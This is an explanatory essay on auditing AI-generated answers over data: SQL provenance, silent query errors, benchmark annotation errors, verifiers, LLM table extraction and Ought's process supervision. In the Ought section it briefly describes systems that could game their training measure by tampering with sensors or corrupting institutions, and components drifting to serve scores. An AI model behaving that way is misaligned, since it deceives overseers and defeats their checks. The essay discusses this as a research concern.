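average = (r1 × 10,000 + r2 × 20,000) ÷ (r1 × 1 + r2 × 1)

With both symbols set to 1, the expression gives 30,000 ÷ 2 = 15,000. Setting r2 to 0 gives 10,000, the average without Corran High. An auditor who doubts a row can set its symbol to 0 to see how much the answer depends on it. The method is more complicated when a query filters on computed totals, for example to list only recipients whose grants add up to more than $50,000, because removing one row can then remove a whole line from the result. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) deals with such conditions,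 which are written in a HAVING clause in SQL.

Provenance depends on how a query is written as well as on its result. Cheney and colleagues show this with their travel website example, where the name HarborCruz appears in both the table of agencies and the table of tours. Two queries that always return the same rows can copy the name from different tables, and so have different where-provenance. Why-provenance can also differ between such queries, but the smallest sets of rows sufficient to produce the answer stay the same for the queries they consider. Auditors comparing traces should therefore compare those sets.

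For the grant query, an auditor can trace the result without special software by keeping the WHERE line and asking for the rows themselves. Suppose the table has a column called grant_id, which holds the number of each grant's report:

```
SELECT grant_id, recipient, amount
FROM grants
WHERE recipient_type = 'school' AND award_year = 2024;
```

This lists the nine grants but not any that the query wrongly left out. The auditor can look for those by putting NOT in front of the conditions, which lists the other rows.

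Even these two lists can omit a row. If a school's grant has no award year, the condition that the year is 2024 evaluates to unknown, and so does its negation. WHERE keeps only rows for which the condition is true, so the grant would appear in neither list. The auditor would notice only by counting the rows in both lists and getting 39 instead of 40.

### Queries that run and give a wrong answer

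Choosing the report year instead of the award year is one way to get a silent failure. A join can cause another. Suppose the staff member wants to include only grants that the foundation has already paid, and the payments table has one row per instalment. The foundation has paid all nine school grants. It paid six of them in one instalment, and the three largest, for $29,000, $30,000 and $31,000, in two. The model writes:

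```
SELECT COUNT(*), AVG(g.amount)
FROM grants g JOIN payments p ON p.grant_id = g.grant_id
WHERE g.recipient_type = 'school' AND g.award_year = 2024;
```

The join makes a row for every matching pair of grant and payment, so the three largest grants appear twice. The resulting 12 rows total $288,000, so the query returns 12 grants averaging $24,000. Changing the count to COUNT(DISTINCT g.grant_id) corrects it to nine but leaves the average at $24,000. Changing the average to AVG(DISTINCT g.amount) gives $23,000, which is also wrong, because four of the nine grants were for $20,000 and DISTINCT includes that amount only once. The query should instead check whether a payment exists for each grant, without joining the tables.

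Missing amounts cause a different error. Suppose the table has no amount for the $31,000 grant and one of the $20,000 grants, because their reports didn't mention one. COUNT(\*) still counts nine rows, but AVG skips the two empty cells and divides $147,000 by seven. The user reads "nine grants averaging $21,000" and may conclude that the foundation gave schools $189,000, when it gave them $198,000. Adding COUNT(amount) to the query would return seven, showing that two amounts are missing. If someone had filled the empty cells with zeros, COUNT(amount) would return nine, and the average would fall to about $16,333.

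The table's categories may also differ from the user's. Suppose the table lists nurseries as a separate type from schools, and two nurseries received grants of $5,000 and $6,000 in 2024. For a trustee who counts nurseries as schools, the right answer is 11 grants averaging $19,000, but the query returns nine averaging $22,000. An auditor can find this problem by listing every value in recipient_type with its number of grants and asking the trustee which values to include.

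An auditor could find the faulty join by reading the query, although they would need to know that a grant can have several payments. In the other two cases, the query is identical to the correct one, so reading it isn't enough. The errors come from what the table contains and what the trustee means by a school.

### How often experts get the SQL wrong

Benchmarks provide some evidence of how often people who know SQL miss such errors. A person writes a reference query for each question, and researchers compare its results with those of AI systems. Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the results match. If the reference query is wrong, the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong.

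In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Zhu, Yoojin Choi and Daniel Kang audited two of these benchmarks. They examined the 498 distinct examples in BIRD Mini-Dev and the 121 examples in Spider 2.0-Snow whose reference queries were public. An AI agent tested each reference query by running smaller queries on the database and reported any problems. Two of the researchers then independently reviewed each example the agent flagged, and all four discussed disagreements. Finally, they looked for the same kinds of error in other examples from the same databases. For BIRD, they also included errors found by an earlier audit.

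They found errors in 263 of the BIRD examples (52.8%) and 76 of the Spider examples (62.8%), which they sorted into four types. An example can have more than one:

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query does not match the logic of the question | The question excludes the end points of a range, but the query includes them | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the schema | The query mixes school districts with schools | 152 | 44 |
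| The query or its notes contain a mistake about the subject | The notes treat "K-12" as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | Two tables have a column that could hold the "doctor's diagnosis" | 78 | 18 |

The K-12 error occurs in a question about which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The benchmark's notes equate these grades with K-12, and the reference query ranks schools by a column for K-12 enrolment. But K-12 also includes kindergarten, so a school with a large kindergarten could come first by mistake. Someone who trusted the notes would have no reason to object to the query.

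A question in Spider asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. The annotators wrote ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5), but the function expects the longitude first. The swap moves the point from the Persian Gulf to northern Ukraine. The query is valid SQL and contains both numbers from the question, so a reader needs to know the function's argument order to notice the error.

Several of the errors resemble those in the grant example. In a database about a student club, one event can have several rows in the budget table, and reference queries did not add them up. In Spider, four queries counted rows that a join or a similar operation had duplicated. The reference queries for California schools omitted a condition that separates schools from districts, because the schema's description marked the relevant column as not useful.

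The headline rates include ambiguous questions, some of which are poor tests of the ability to write SQL. In seven Spider examples, a system had to remove quotation marks from its output to pass, but the question didn't mention this. If every example with an ambiguous question is excluded, even those that also had another error, at least 185 faulty examples remain in BIRD (37%) and 58 in Spider (48%). The true rates could also be higher, because the researchers did not review every example that the agent had passed, and the agent had missed 23 of the 161 errors from the earlier audit of BIRD. The researchers rejected 46 of the 274 alarms it raised on BIRD as false.

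Correcting the errors changed which systems appeared to be best. Jin and Zhu took 100 random examples from BIRD's larger development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. The correlation between the rankings before and after correction was only 0.32, on a scale where 1 means the same order. With 100 questions, each answer is worth a percentage point, so the exact places shouldn't be taken too seriously. CHESS's improvement is easier to explain, because on 12 questions correcting the reference query alone changed its mark from wrong to right. For 11 of those, its original query matched the corrected one, so the benchmark had been marking correct answers as wrong.

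BIRD's creators had used double-blind annotation followed by expert review, and the Spider 2.0 team had corrected 45% of its examples in one round of validation and 5% in the next. So even experts who review SQL with some care can approve wrong queries. More than half of the faulty examples in each benchmark involved misreading the data or schema. Jin and Zhu say they could find these errors only by examining the database, so an auditor needs permission to run queries as well as the text of the query under review. Annotators aren't an exact comparison for an organisation's own staff, because they move between dozens of unfamiliar databases, while an accountant may know the grants table well. User studies that give people an explanation of generated SQL more directly test their ability to find errors.

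### Programs that accept or reject a query

A verifier is a program that receives the question, the schema and a query, and decides whether to accept the query. It has no reference query to compare with. *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation* (Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods, all using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In SQL critique, the simplest method, a model judges whether the query answers the question. In round-trip critique, one model translates the query back into a question without seeing the original question. Another model scores the similarity of the two questions from 1 to 5, and the verifier accepts the query if the score is 4 or 5. If the grant query used report_year, the translation might be "How many grants reported in 2024 went to schools?", and the comparison could reveal that this differs from the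 original question.

The third method, synthetic execution, tests the query on a few invented rows of data. A model creates the rows and works out what the answer to the question should be on them. The verifier then runs the query and rejects it if the result is different. A test for the grant question could have one school with an award in 2024 and a report in 2025. The expected count is one, but a query that filters on report_year would return zero. The test catches this error only if the model that works out the expected answer takes "2024 grants" to mean the year of the award. If it misreads the question the same way as the model that wrote the query, the wrong query will pass.

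Alrashed and colleagues tested the methods on questions from BIRD, Spider and a third benchmark, KaggleDBQA. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested another verifier on 1,521 queries from BIRD. The table gives the share of wrong queries each verifier accepted and the share of correct queries it rejected. The TraceSQL figures are calculated from the paper's results for each database.

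| Verifier | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SQL critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 65.8% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |
| TraceSQL | 40.8% | 35.1% |

Requiring all three verifiers to accept a query catches about 64% of the wrong ones but also rejects nearly a third of the correct ones. Alrashed and colleagues report results for a system that declines to answer when the verifiers reject its query. Without verifiers, the system answered every question and was right 73% of the time. With all three, it answered 59.2% of the questions and got 83.1% of those right. Per 100 questions, the verifiers removed about 17 wrong answers and 24 right ones. This trade-off is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A foundation reporting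 to its trustees would probably accept it, but one in six of the remaining answers would still be wrong.

These error rates depend on the benchmarks' reference queries, many of which are themselves wrong. Alrashed and colleagues examined 90 reference queries that synthetic execution had rejected and found real problems in 63 cases, including ambiguous questions. One query selected New York when the question asked for the area burned in North Carolina in 2006. Another counted the cities in Orange County, Virginia, without DISTINCT. The result was right for that county, but the same query would count 36 cities in Loudoun County, where the table has 36 rows for 16 cities. After adjusting for such errors, they estimated that synthetic execution wrongly rejects only about 4% of correct queries and accepts about 41% of wrong ones. The low rejection rate for correct queries makes the method much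 more usable, but it accepts too many wrong queries to replace reading the query.

TraceSQL is meant to make the verdict itself easier to check. It describes each query with 67 named features, and a classifier made of seven small decision trees uses them to estimate the probability that the query is correct. A program extracts ten of the features from the SQL, such as whether it uses DISTINCT or LIMIT. Most of the others depend on a language model's judgement, such as whether the query groups the data as the question requires. An auditor can look up the features behind a rejection and dispute them, which is impossible when a verifier returns only a score. But to dispute "the grouping does not match", the auditor must compare the question with the query, just as they would have without the verifier.

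TraceSQL's accuracy was 62.46%, compared with 57.46% for GradeSQL-7B, a verifier that gives only a score. The database results imply that 872 of the 1,521 queries were correct, so accepting every query would have given an accuracy of 57.3%. TraceSQL therefore improves on having no verifier by about five percentage points, and GradeSQL-7B hardly improves on it. Shukla and colleagues also report an F1 score of 66.47%, which combines the share of accepted queries that are correct with the share of correct queries that are accepted, but accepting every query would score higher, at 72.9%. A fairer summary is the ROC-AUC of 64.48%, which is the probability that TraceSQL ranks a randomly chosen correct query above a randomly chosen wrong one, compared with 50% for guessing.

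TraceSQL accepted 60.17% of BIRD's own reference queries. That would be a poor result if all the queries were correct, but Jin and Zhu had to correct the SQL in 41 of their 100 examples. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether TraceSQL rejected the faulty queries.

### From the result back to prose

The database returns two numbers, 9 and 22000, and a model turns them into a sentence such as "Nine of the 2024 grants went to schools, and they averaged $22,000." This step can introduce errors even if the query is correct. The model may write "nine schools" when one school received two grants, describe the average as a total, or add that schools received more than in 2023, although the query did not cover 2023. The system should show the query result next to the sentence so the user can compare them.

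A program can take over part of this comparison if the model writes a reference to each value instead of the value itself. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, call their version of this method SymGen. For the grant question, the model might write:

```
{count} of the 2024 grants went to schools, and they averaged ${average}.
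```

A program then replaces each name in braces with the value from the query's result, so the model can't mistype the average. The program also records where each value came from, so the user can point at $22,000 and see the cell it came from. If the model does arithmetic, such as adding two values, it can write the addition as a formula on the references, which the user can also check.

Linking the numbers after the model has written the text is much less reliable. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues tested both approaches on 20 summaries of basketball games, and three of the researchers judged every reference. SymGen's references pointed to the right field in more than 99% of cases with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A program that searched the data for each value and linked every match was right in only 35% and 46% of cases. A match is weak evidence when many fields hold the same number. For example,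 searching the grants table for $20,000 would find four different grants.

The text was about as good as ordinary model output on short biographies, but generally somewhat worse on the basketball games, whose data had a more complicated structure. Some references also failed because they named a field that the program couldn't find. In a study with human readers, the references reduced the average time to verify a text by 20%. These results come from 2023 models, so the failure rates may be out of date, but the program is guaranteed to copy any cell that a reference names, regardless of the model.

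The guarantee covers only the values, and the model still writes the words around them. It could write "the grants came to ${average} in total", and the program would insert the correct average into a false sentence. It can also leave out references, as SymGen did in parts of its summaries. A simple check would flag any digit in the finished text that did not come from a reference, but it would miss claims without digits, such as "most of our grants went to schools".

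With references in the text and provenance for the query, a reader could trace the $22,000 to the query's result, then to the nine rows behind it, and use each row's grant_id to find the report. If a model filled in those rows from the reports, somebody may need to check the rows too.

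## Turning documents into tables so that they can be queried

Aggregative questions, which call for a count, an average or a maximum, depend on many records at once. Lin (2026) explains in *Structure-then-Query* that vector search would handle these questions badly even without the cut-off at k passages, because embeddings capture roughly what a document is about. A search for people born before 1985 can therefore return biographies of people born in any year. A database can apply the condition exactly, but someone has to put the years of birth in a column first. In the grant example, someone had already filled in the table from the reports. Several recent systems use a language model to fill in the table.

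### How S-RAG builds and queries a table

*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, S-RAG, built at the company AI21 Labs. It works on collections in which each document describes one thing and all the things are of the same kind, such as hotels or job applicants.

S-RAG starts by inferring a schema. GPT-4o reads 12 sample documents and drafts a list of columns, then revises the list over three more rounds using 10 sample questions. Each column gets a name, a type, a description and a few example values. A model then reads each document in the collection and fills in one row for it, following the column descriptions. A program checks that each value has the right type, stores the rows in an SQL table and calculates statistics for each column, such as the largest number or the list of distinct words.

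When a user asks a question, a model receives the schema and these statistics and writes an SQL query. The lists of distinct words supply the sample values that text-to-SQL models often need. The database runs the query, and a model writes the answer from the result.

Applied to the foundation's reports, each step could let in a different error:

| Step | Carried out by | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
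| Choose and describe the columns | Model (judgement) | One column for "year", which could mean the award or the report |
| Fill in a row for each report | Model (judgement) | The amount is the cost of the whole project |
| Check the type of each value | Program (mechanical) | A wrong amount passes because it is a number |
| Calculate column statistics | Program (mechanical) | The largest amount is a misread one |
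| Translate the question into SQL | Model (judgement) | The query filters on the wrong column |
| Run the query | Database (mechanical) | The count includes a row with the wrong type |
| Word the answer | Model (judgement) | The sentence describes the average as a total |

Text-to-SQL on an existing database does not involve the first two judgements, which the model makes before the user asks anything. Misreading a report affects one row, but a vague column description can affect every row.

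### RAG and structured querying on the same documents

Koshorek and colleagues compared S-RAG with three other systems on three collections. Hotels has 350 invented hotel pages and 193 questions. World Cup has the Wikipedia articles on the 22 football tournaments from 1930 to 2022, with their main summary tables removed, and more than 80 questions. FinanceBench, a public benchmark, has 360 long financial documents and 150 questions, 50 of which its creators classed as aggregative.

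The vector RAG system kept the top 40 chunks, each 500 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). A second system gave the model as many documents as would fit, cutting each off at 20,000 tokens, and the third was OpenAI's commercial file search. The researchers ran S-RAG once with the schema it inferred and once with a schema they had prepared, which had every column the questions needed. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it right or wrong. The table gives the share it marked right:

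| System | Hotels | World Cup | FinanceBench (aggregative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector RAG | 33.1% | 67.6% | 59.8% |
| As many documents as fit | 47.3% | 44.1% | 4.0% |
| OpenAI file search | 18.4% | 56.6% | 59.3% |
| S-RAG, inferred schema | 51.8% | 76.9% | 23.4% |
| S-RAG, prepared schema | 89.9% | 85.6% | 72.5% |

With the prepared schema, S-RAG had the best score on every collection. With the inferred schema it beat vector RAG on Hotels and World Cup but did far worse on FinanceBench, where it answered fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly. Koshorek and colleagues say that preparing the schema took only a few hours, which is little time for a collection that people will query for years. But they knew which questions the schema had to support, and a foundation would know only some of its own.

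The Hotels result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers generated a record for each hotel and then had a model turn it into a web page, so one schema was guaranteed to fit every page. The World Cup result has a different weakness, because the model o3 answered 71.2% of those questions correctly without any documents. Vector RAG scored lower with the same model and the articles, although in that setup o3 was instructed to use only what it had retrieved. On Hotels, o3 scored 4.9% without documents, so it could answer few of those questions from memory.

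The comparison otherwise somewhat favored Vector RAG, which used o3, a stronger reasoning model than the GPT-4o that worded S-RAG's answers. In *Scalable RAG*, Hasson, Chakravarty and colleagues (2026) of Cohesity, another company, later ran S-RAG on Hotels with an inferred schema and a different judge model. It scored 46.6%, reasonably close to the original 51.8%. They did not repeat the test with a prepared schema.

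One World Cup question asked for the average number of goals per tournament. The right answer is 123.64, or 2,720 goals over 22 tournaments. Vector RAG had information on only 13 of them and added up 1,739 goals:

1,739 ÷ 13 ≈ 133.8

The division is correct. If the 13 totals were also correct, the nine missing tournaments had 981 goals, an average of 109, and leaving them out raised the result by about ten. Forty chunks could have covered all 22 tournaments, so the cut-off alone doesn't explain the gap. Of the roughly 830 chunks in the articles, the search evidently took several from some articles and none from others. The system that read as many documents as would fit covered only eight tournaments and answered 119.25. S-RAG averaged a column with 22 rows and got 123.64.

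Vector RAG's answer included the number of tournaments it had used (13), so a football fan could have caught the mistake, but someone asking about a private collection usually couldn't catch a similar one.

S-RAG's trouble on FinanceBench came from the schema it inferred. One column was described only as "The capital expenditure of the company", with no unit. The model recorded one million as 1 for one document and one billion as 1 for another, and both values passed the type check. A query for their average would return 1 instead of 500.5 million, and a query for the larger value would return a tie. Rescaling the whole column can't correct both values because they use different units, so repairing it requires going back to the documents. A description that specified the full number, with 1000000 as an example, would probably have prevented the error.

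### Wrong cells behind a correct query

The foundation's table has 40 rows and five columns that a model would have to fill in, or 200 cells. Suppose that the model gets three of them wrong. Elm Park Academy never calls itself a school, and the model enters it as a college. Another school's report says that its new classrooms cost $76,000, of which the foundation paid $31,000, and the model enters $76,000. Marlow Museum spent a 2024 grant of $15,000 on school visits, and the model enters the museum as a school. The table shows what the query on the award year returns as these errors add up:

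| State of the table | Count | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells correct | 9 | $198,000 | $22,000 |
| Elm Park Academy entered as a college | 8 | $178,000 | $22,250 |
| The $31,000 grant also entered as $76,000 | 8 | $223,000 | $27,875 |
| Marlow Museum also entered as a school | 9 | $238,000 | $26,444 |

With 1.5% of the cells wrong, the average is about 20% too high. The count is right only because two errors cancel out. The SQL is correct in all four cases, so reading it would reveal none of these errors.

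The effect of a wrong cell depends on its column. A wrong type or year can add a row to the result or remove one. A wrong amount doesn't change the count, but it shifts the average by the error divided by the number of rows. For the classrooms, that is $45,000 ÷ 9 = $5,000 if the other cells are right. Among 900 grants, the same error would shift the average by $50, but a query for the largest grant would still return the wrong answer.

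Chao, Guan and colleagues (2025) found in *Relational Deep Dive* that a model working alone made such errors in up to 30% of rows on their hardest datasets. If each row independently had a 30% chance of an error, all nine school rows would be correct only 4% of the time (0.7⁹). With a 1% chance, they would all be correct 91% of the time.

*Beyond Isolated Dots* (Zhong, Mo et al., 2025) tested 12 models on 447 tables that people had compiled from academic, financial, legal and medical documents. The models received the column definitions and had to fill in the rows. The best score was 42.7% on a measure that penalises both wrong cells and missing ones. In a version where the models could browse the documents, they generally found 80% to 90% of the rows but filled in only about half of the cells. Six of the models scored 84% to 91% on numbers they could copy, but 44% to 59% on financial figures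 they had to calculate and 19% to 30% on summaries of text.

A low score on this benchmark isn't always the model's fault. A graduate student with search tools scored above 85% on a small sample of the financial and legal tables, but only 42% on the academic ones and 34% on the medical ones. For the foundation, the results suggest that a model would copy most amounts correctly if the report states them plainly. Filling in the column for whether a recipient is a school takes more interpretation, and that column determines which rows the query counts.

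### Checking cells against the documents

An auditor can check a cell quickly if the system stores the passage it came from. For the $76,000 cell, that passage might be "The new classrooms cost $76,000, including $31,000 from the foundation." A person reading it needs only a few seconds to notice that the model took the wrong number.

However, models are unreliable at naming the right passage. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) proposes giving the same model only the named passage, asking the same question again, and calling the passage verifiable if the answer is unchanged. Roughly half of the named passages failed this test. When a passage fails, the person checking may have to read the whole document. A pass shows that the passage is enough to produce the value, but not that the value is correct. A model that mistakes the cost of the classrooms for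 the grant will probably make the same mistake when it reads that sentence alone.

An auditor could verify the answer about school grants by checking 58 of the 200 cells, if all the cells are correct. For each of the nine rows in the result, the auditor has to check the type, the year and the amount, 27 cells in all. Each of the other 31 rows needs only one correct cell that rules it out, such as a type of "museum" or a year of 2023. With 40,000 reports, the auditor could check the rows in the result and a random sample of the excluded ones, using the sampling arithmetic that lawyers use for discarded documents. Sorting the result by amount would also put the $76,000 grant at the top of the list, where it would be easy to notice.

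Some documents include totals that can be used to check the extracted table. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) uses public accounts in which the lines under each heading must add up to a reported total. When the lines under a heading don't match their total, a program can identify which part of the table has the error. A comparison with the foundation's ledger would show a gap of $40,000 after the three errors above, but not where the errors are.

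Having a model check the table for mistakes is less dependable. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) reports that models' success at finding wrong cells depended on the table's layout, and that wide tables were harder than compact ones. Even when given the locations of the errors, the models had substantial difficulty answering correctly.

Chao and colleagues direct people to the cells most likely to be wrong. Their system, ReDD, takes the model's activations as it writes each value, and a small classifier for each layer of the model turns them into a probability of error. Someone labels a sample of values as right or wrong, and the system uses the labels to decide which patterns of probabilities to flag for review. The user chooses a tolerance α, and the system aims for:

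Pr(the value is flagged, given that it is wrong) ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.1 and 50 wrong cells, the system should flag at least 45 of them on average. Staff would also have to review any correct cells it flags. In the experiments, the share of wrong rows fell below 1% after correction.

The guarantee assumes that the labelled values are exchangeable with the rest, roughly as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. That assumption would fail if staff labelled reports from 2022 and the schools used a new form in 2024. The labels can also come from a majority vote of stronger models, in which case the guarantee covers disagreements with those models, not errors as a person would judge them. Another weakness is that the proof sets the flagging rule using only labelled errors, while the algorithm as described uses all the labelled values. If 95% of the values are correct, a rule could meet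 a 90% target over all of them without flagging any of the wrong ones.

### Building structure for one question at a time

S-RAG fills in its table before anyone asks a question, so users can only query the columns that someone anticipated, while ReDD designs its tables for each question. Lin's AnnoIndex combines the two approaches by extracting some fields in advance and adding others when a question needs them. It tries text patterns first, then small models, and uses a large model only for the documents that remain. Keeping the new values for later questions saves money, but a wrong value extracted for one question could also affect later answers.

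Hasson and colleagues' system, ScalableRAG, needs no table in advance. An agent, a model that calls tools repeatedly, writes text patterns, and a program applies them to every document. In the foundation's case, the first pattern might be "school or academy". The program splits the 40 reports into those that match and those that don't, and saves each set under a name. The agent can then apply a second pattern to the matching set, extract the amounts with a third, and have the program average them. After each split, the program returns excerpts from both sets. After each extraction, it reports how many documents yielded a value.

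Hasson and colleagues call the result exact in execution, meaning that every set contains all the documents that match its pattern and every total covers the whole set. They add that nothing guarantees that the pattern captures what the user meant. An auditor can read the pattern and dispute it, as they could with a Boolean query.

On a smaller version of Hotels, with 50 pages and 138 questions, ScalableRAG scored 71.7% and S-RAG with an inferred schema scored 35.5%. When the researchers removed the saved sets but kept the text patterns, ScalableRAG's score fell to 38.4%, so most of its advantage came from keeping and combining the sets. On the full 350 pages, the scores were closer, at 56.0% for ScalableRAG and 46.6% for S-RAG, and the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. A version of ScalableRAG with a light index scored 62.4%. All these scores are well below the 89.9% that Koshorek and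 colleagues reported with a prepared schema, though the models and judges differ.

ScalableRAG also scored 81.5% on a collection of five million documents, but each of the 100 test questions required facts from only a few linked articles, so the score doesn't show whether the system can count correctly across millions of documents. Tests of aggregative questions still use small collections. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026), for example, has 362 questions about 45 research papers, and no correct answer contains more than 29 items.

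### Database operators run by a language model

Another approach keeps the form of a database query but has a model evaluate the conditions. *Semantic Operators* (2024) describes LOTUS, a system with filters, joins, rankings and summaries that users define in ordinary language. A user could filter the grant reports with the condition "the recipient is a school". The model would check whether each report meets it, so no one would have to create a column for the type of recipient.

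Running a strong model on every row takes a lot of computation, and a join takes even more because the model has to judge every pair. Joining 1,000 reports with 1,000 invoices takes a million judgements. LOTUS therefore uses a method that needs less computation for many of the cases, with a probabilistic guarantee that the result will be close to the full procedure's. The user sets an accuracy target and an allowed probability of missing it. In one fact-checking test, with a target of 0.9 and an allowed probability of 0.2, this approach ran 1.7 times as fast as the full procedure and kept 99.8% of its accuracy.

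The guarantee is relative to the full procedure, which *Semantic Operators* calls the gold algorithm and which can itself be wrong. Suppose 1,000 reports in a large collection come from schools. The strong model labels 1,000 reports as coming from schools, but only 850 of them do. A cheaper version that returns 900 of the 1,000 labeled reports meets a recall target of 90%. If the 100 it drops all come from schools, it has found only 750 of the 1,000 actual school reports, or 75%. *PROBE* (2026) also defines a filter's result by the model's labels, and states that it does not treat those labels as the truth.

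*SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) saves work by reusing the results of earlier filters. If the system already has a list of reports from schools, it can check only those when a user asks for reports from primary schools. A model might misjudge how two filters are related, so the system audits a sample and calculates bounds on precision and recall. If the bounds miss the user's target, it runs the model on more documents. A misjudged relation therefore makes the query slower but doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

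To get a guarantee about the truth, people have to label some of the records. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) estimates the average that human labels would give over a whole collection, using model labels for every record and human labels for a few. In a simple version of this method, a model labels 30% of 10,000 reports as coming from schools. Staff read 200 at random and find 14 school reports that the model missed and four that it wrongly labelled as school reports. The correction is (14 − 4) ÷ 200, or five percentage points, so the estimate becomes 35%, give or take about four points. The paper's method is more elaborate, partly because it has to remain valid when staff decide as they go whether to read more. The result is a sound estimate of the share of school reports, but it doesn't identify the other reports that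 the model mislabelled.

### Questions that fit no schema

S-RAG puts one row per document in a single table and leaves out columns that would hold lists. This design doesn't fit a report that covers three grants or a folder that mixes reports with minutes and invoices. Hasson and colleagues also tested S-RAG on MuSiQue, a benchmark with 11,656 documents on many subjects, where it scored 3.3%, compared with 38.5% for ordinary vector RAG. One question is about which county a person's birthplace is in, and no single set of columns would suit people, villages and counties.

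Several tables can cover some of these cases. For a question about treatment costs in New York hospitals, ReDD creates one table of treatments and another of hospitals, and joins them on the hospital's name. The auditor has to check whether two spellings of a name refer to the same hospital. ScalableRAG has trouble with such joins because its sets consist of whole documents. Hasson and colleagues suggest that systems with several tables may handle these joins better.

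Other questions need a judgement that nobody can reduce to a column in advance. Lin's example is whether a local environmental regulation conflicts with a higher law, which requires reading both. Similarly, the foundation's staff might ask why school building projects ran late. The table could include a column for the reason, but someone would have to choose the categories before reading the explanations, and a delay with three connected causes would fit none of them well.

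A table can still narrow what the model has to read. In S-RAG's hybrid mode, the SQL query returns a list of documents instead of an answer, and ordinary RAG then runs on those documents. With a prepared schema, this scored 70.2% on all 150 FinanceBench questions, compared with 67.7% for vector RAG, a difference of about four questions. For the late projects, the query could select the nine school grants and a model could read all nine reports in full. An auditor would read the query to check the selection and compare the model's explanations with the text they cite.

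If a cell is empty or wrong, filtering first can wrongly exclude a report, and the model then never reads it. In the position paper *Bridging OLAP and RAG*, Maio and Rizzi (2026) propose a separate, named group for documents whose values a system can't determine reliably. They report no experiments, but the idea is easy to apply. A report with no clear award year would go into an "unknown year" group, and the answer could show that the system had read nine reports and set two aside, so that the staff member could open those two.

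## Splitting a question into steps that can each be checked

When a query selects the school grants and a model then reads their reports, an auditor who finds a mistake in the model's reading doesn't have to redo the selection. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a general method of breaking a sophisticated reasoning task into many small, mostly independent tasks. A program called a recipe describes how to divide the task.

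Ought is a research organisation that developed Elicit, an AI assistant that answers questions about scientific papers. In *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum. Process-based systems, at one end, divide a task into steps that people can understand and supervise directly. Process supervision means judging and correcting these steps. Outcome-based systems, at the other end, are trained as a whole to improve their final results.

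### Why Ought preferred to supervise steps

An outcome-based system for answering questions might be a single neural network that learns from ratings of its answers. A process-based one could have separate networks for writing search queries, picking out relevant text and summarising it, each trained on human examples or feedback for its own task. Many systems fall in between. WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web, learned its search strategies from ratings of the final answers.

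Ought's first reason for preferring process supervision is that people often can't observe the outcome. They can examine the evidence and assumptions behind a forecast of a vaccine's effects in 30 years today, even though they can't score the forecast until then. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, though they had never launched one before, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them.

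The second reason is that a system can learn to exploit the measure of success. Training can only reward what somebody measures, such as a user's rating, and a bad answer can look good. Ought feared that highly capable systems would eventually raise their scores by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions, if that was easier than doing the task. It argued that people might avoid this if they understood each component's role and had reason to believe the component would fulfil it. Reviewers can also misjudge a step, so checking steps reduces the dependence on imperfect ratings but doesn't remove it.

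But Ought also expected strong pressure to train all the components together, because doing so can almost always improve a chosen score. The components may then stop doing the jobs people gave them. For example, a network that once picked out relevant passages might start passing on whatever text helps the next network score well. Ought hoped that process-based systems could include an evaluator that rejects such changes. A reader replied that operators would have little reason to add one if joint training gave better results. The reader thought separate components were more likely to survive because they save money, as when many kinds of robot share one vision network.

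### Finding the placebo in a clinical trial

In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign participants at random to groups called arms. A placebo is an inactive treatment that resembles the real one. Suppose that a paper reports an invented trial of iron tablets for runners, and a user asks whether it used a placebo and what the placebo was. A recipe could divide the question like this:

| Step | Result | What a reader can check |
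|---|---|---|
| Find the paragraphs on the trial arms | Paragraphs 6 and 9 | Whether other paragraphs describe the arms |
| Extract the arms | An iron group and a control group | Whether the paper names any others |
| Describe each arm | One took iron tablets, the other lactose tablets | The wording of paragraph 6 |
| Look for a placebo arm | The control group | Whether its tablets had an active ingredient |
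| Ask whether participants could tell the arms apart | No, the tablets looked identical | The wording of paragraph 9 |
| Name the placebo | A lactose tablet | Whether this matches the description of the control group |

If the first step missed paragraph 9, the system would have no evidence that the tablets looked identical and might answer that the use of a placebo was unclear. A reader could add the missing paragraph and rerun the later steps.

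Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, tested a procedure of this kind at Ought. Elicit's existing method ranked a paper's paragraphs and gave only the top one to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model. For 71% of 48 trials, it correctly judged whether there was a placebo. In all 14 mistakes, it missed a placebo because the ranking had not found the paragraph that stated it most clearly.

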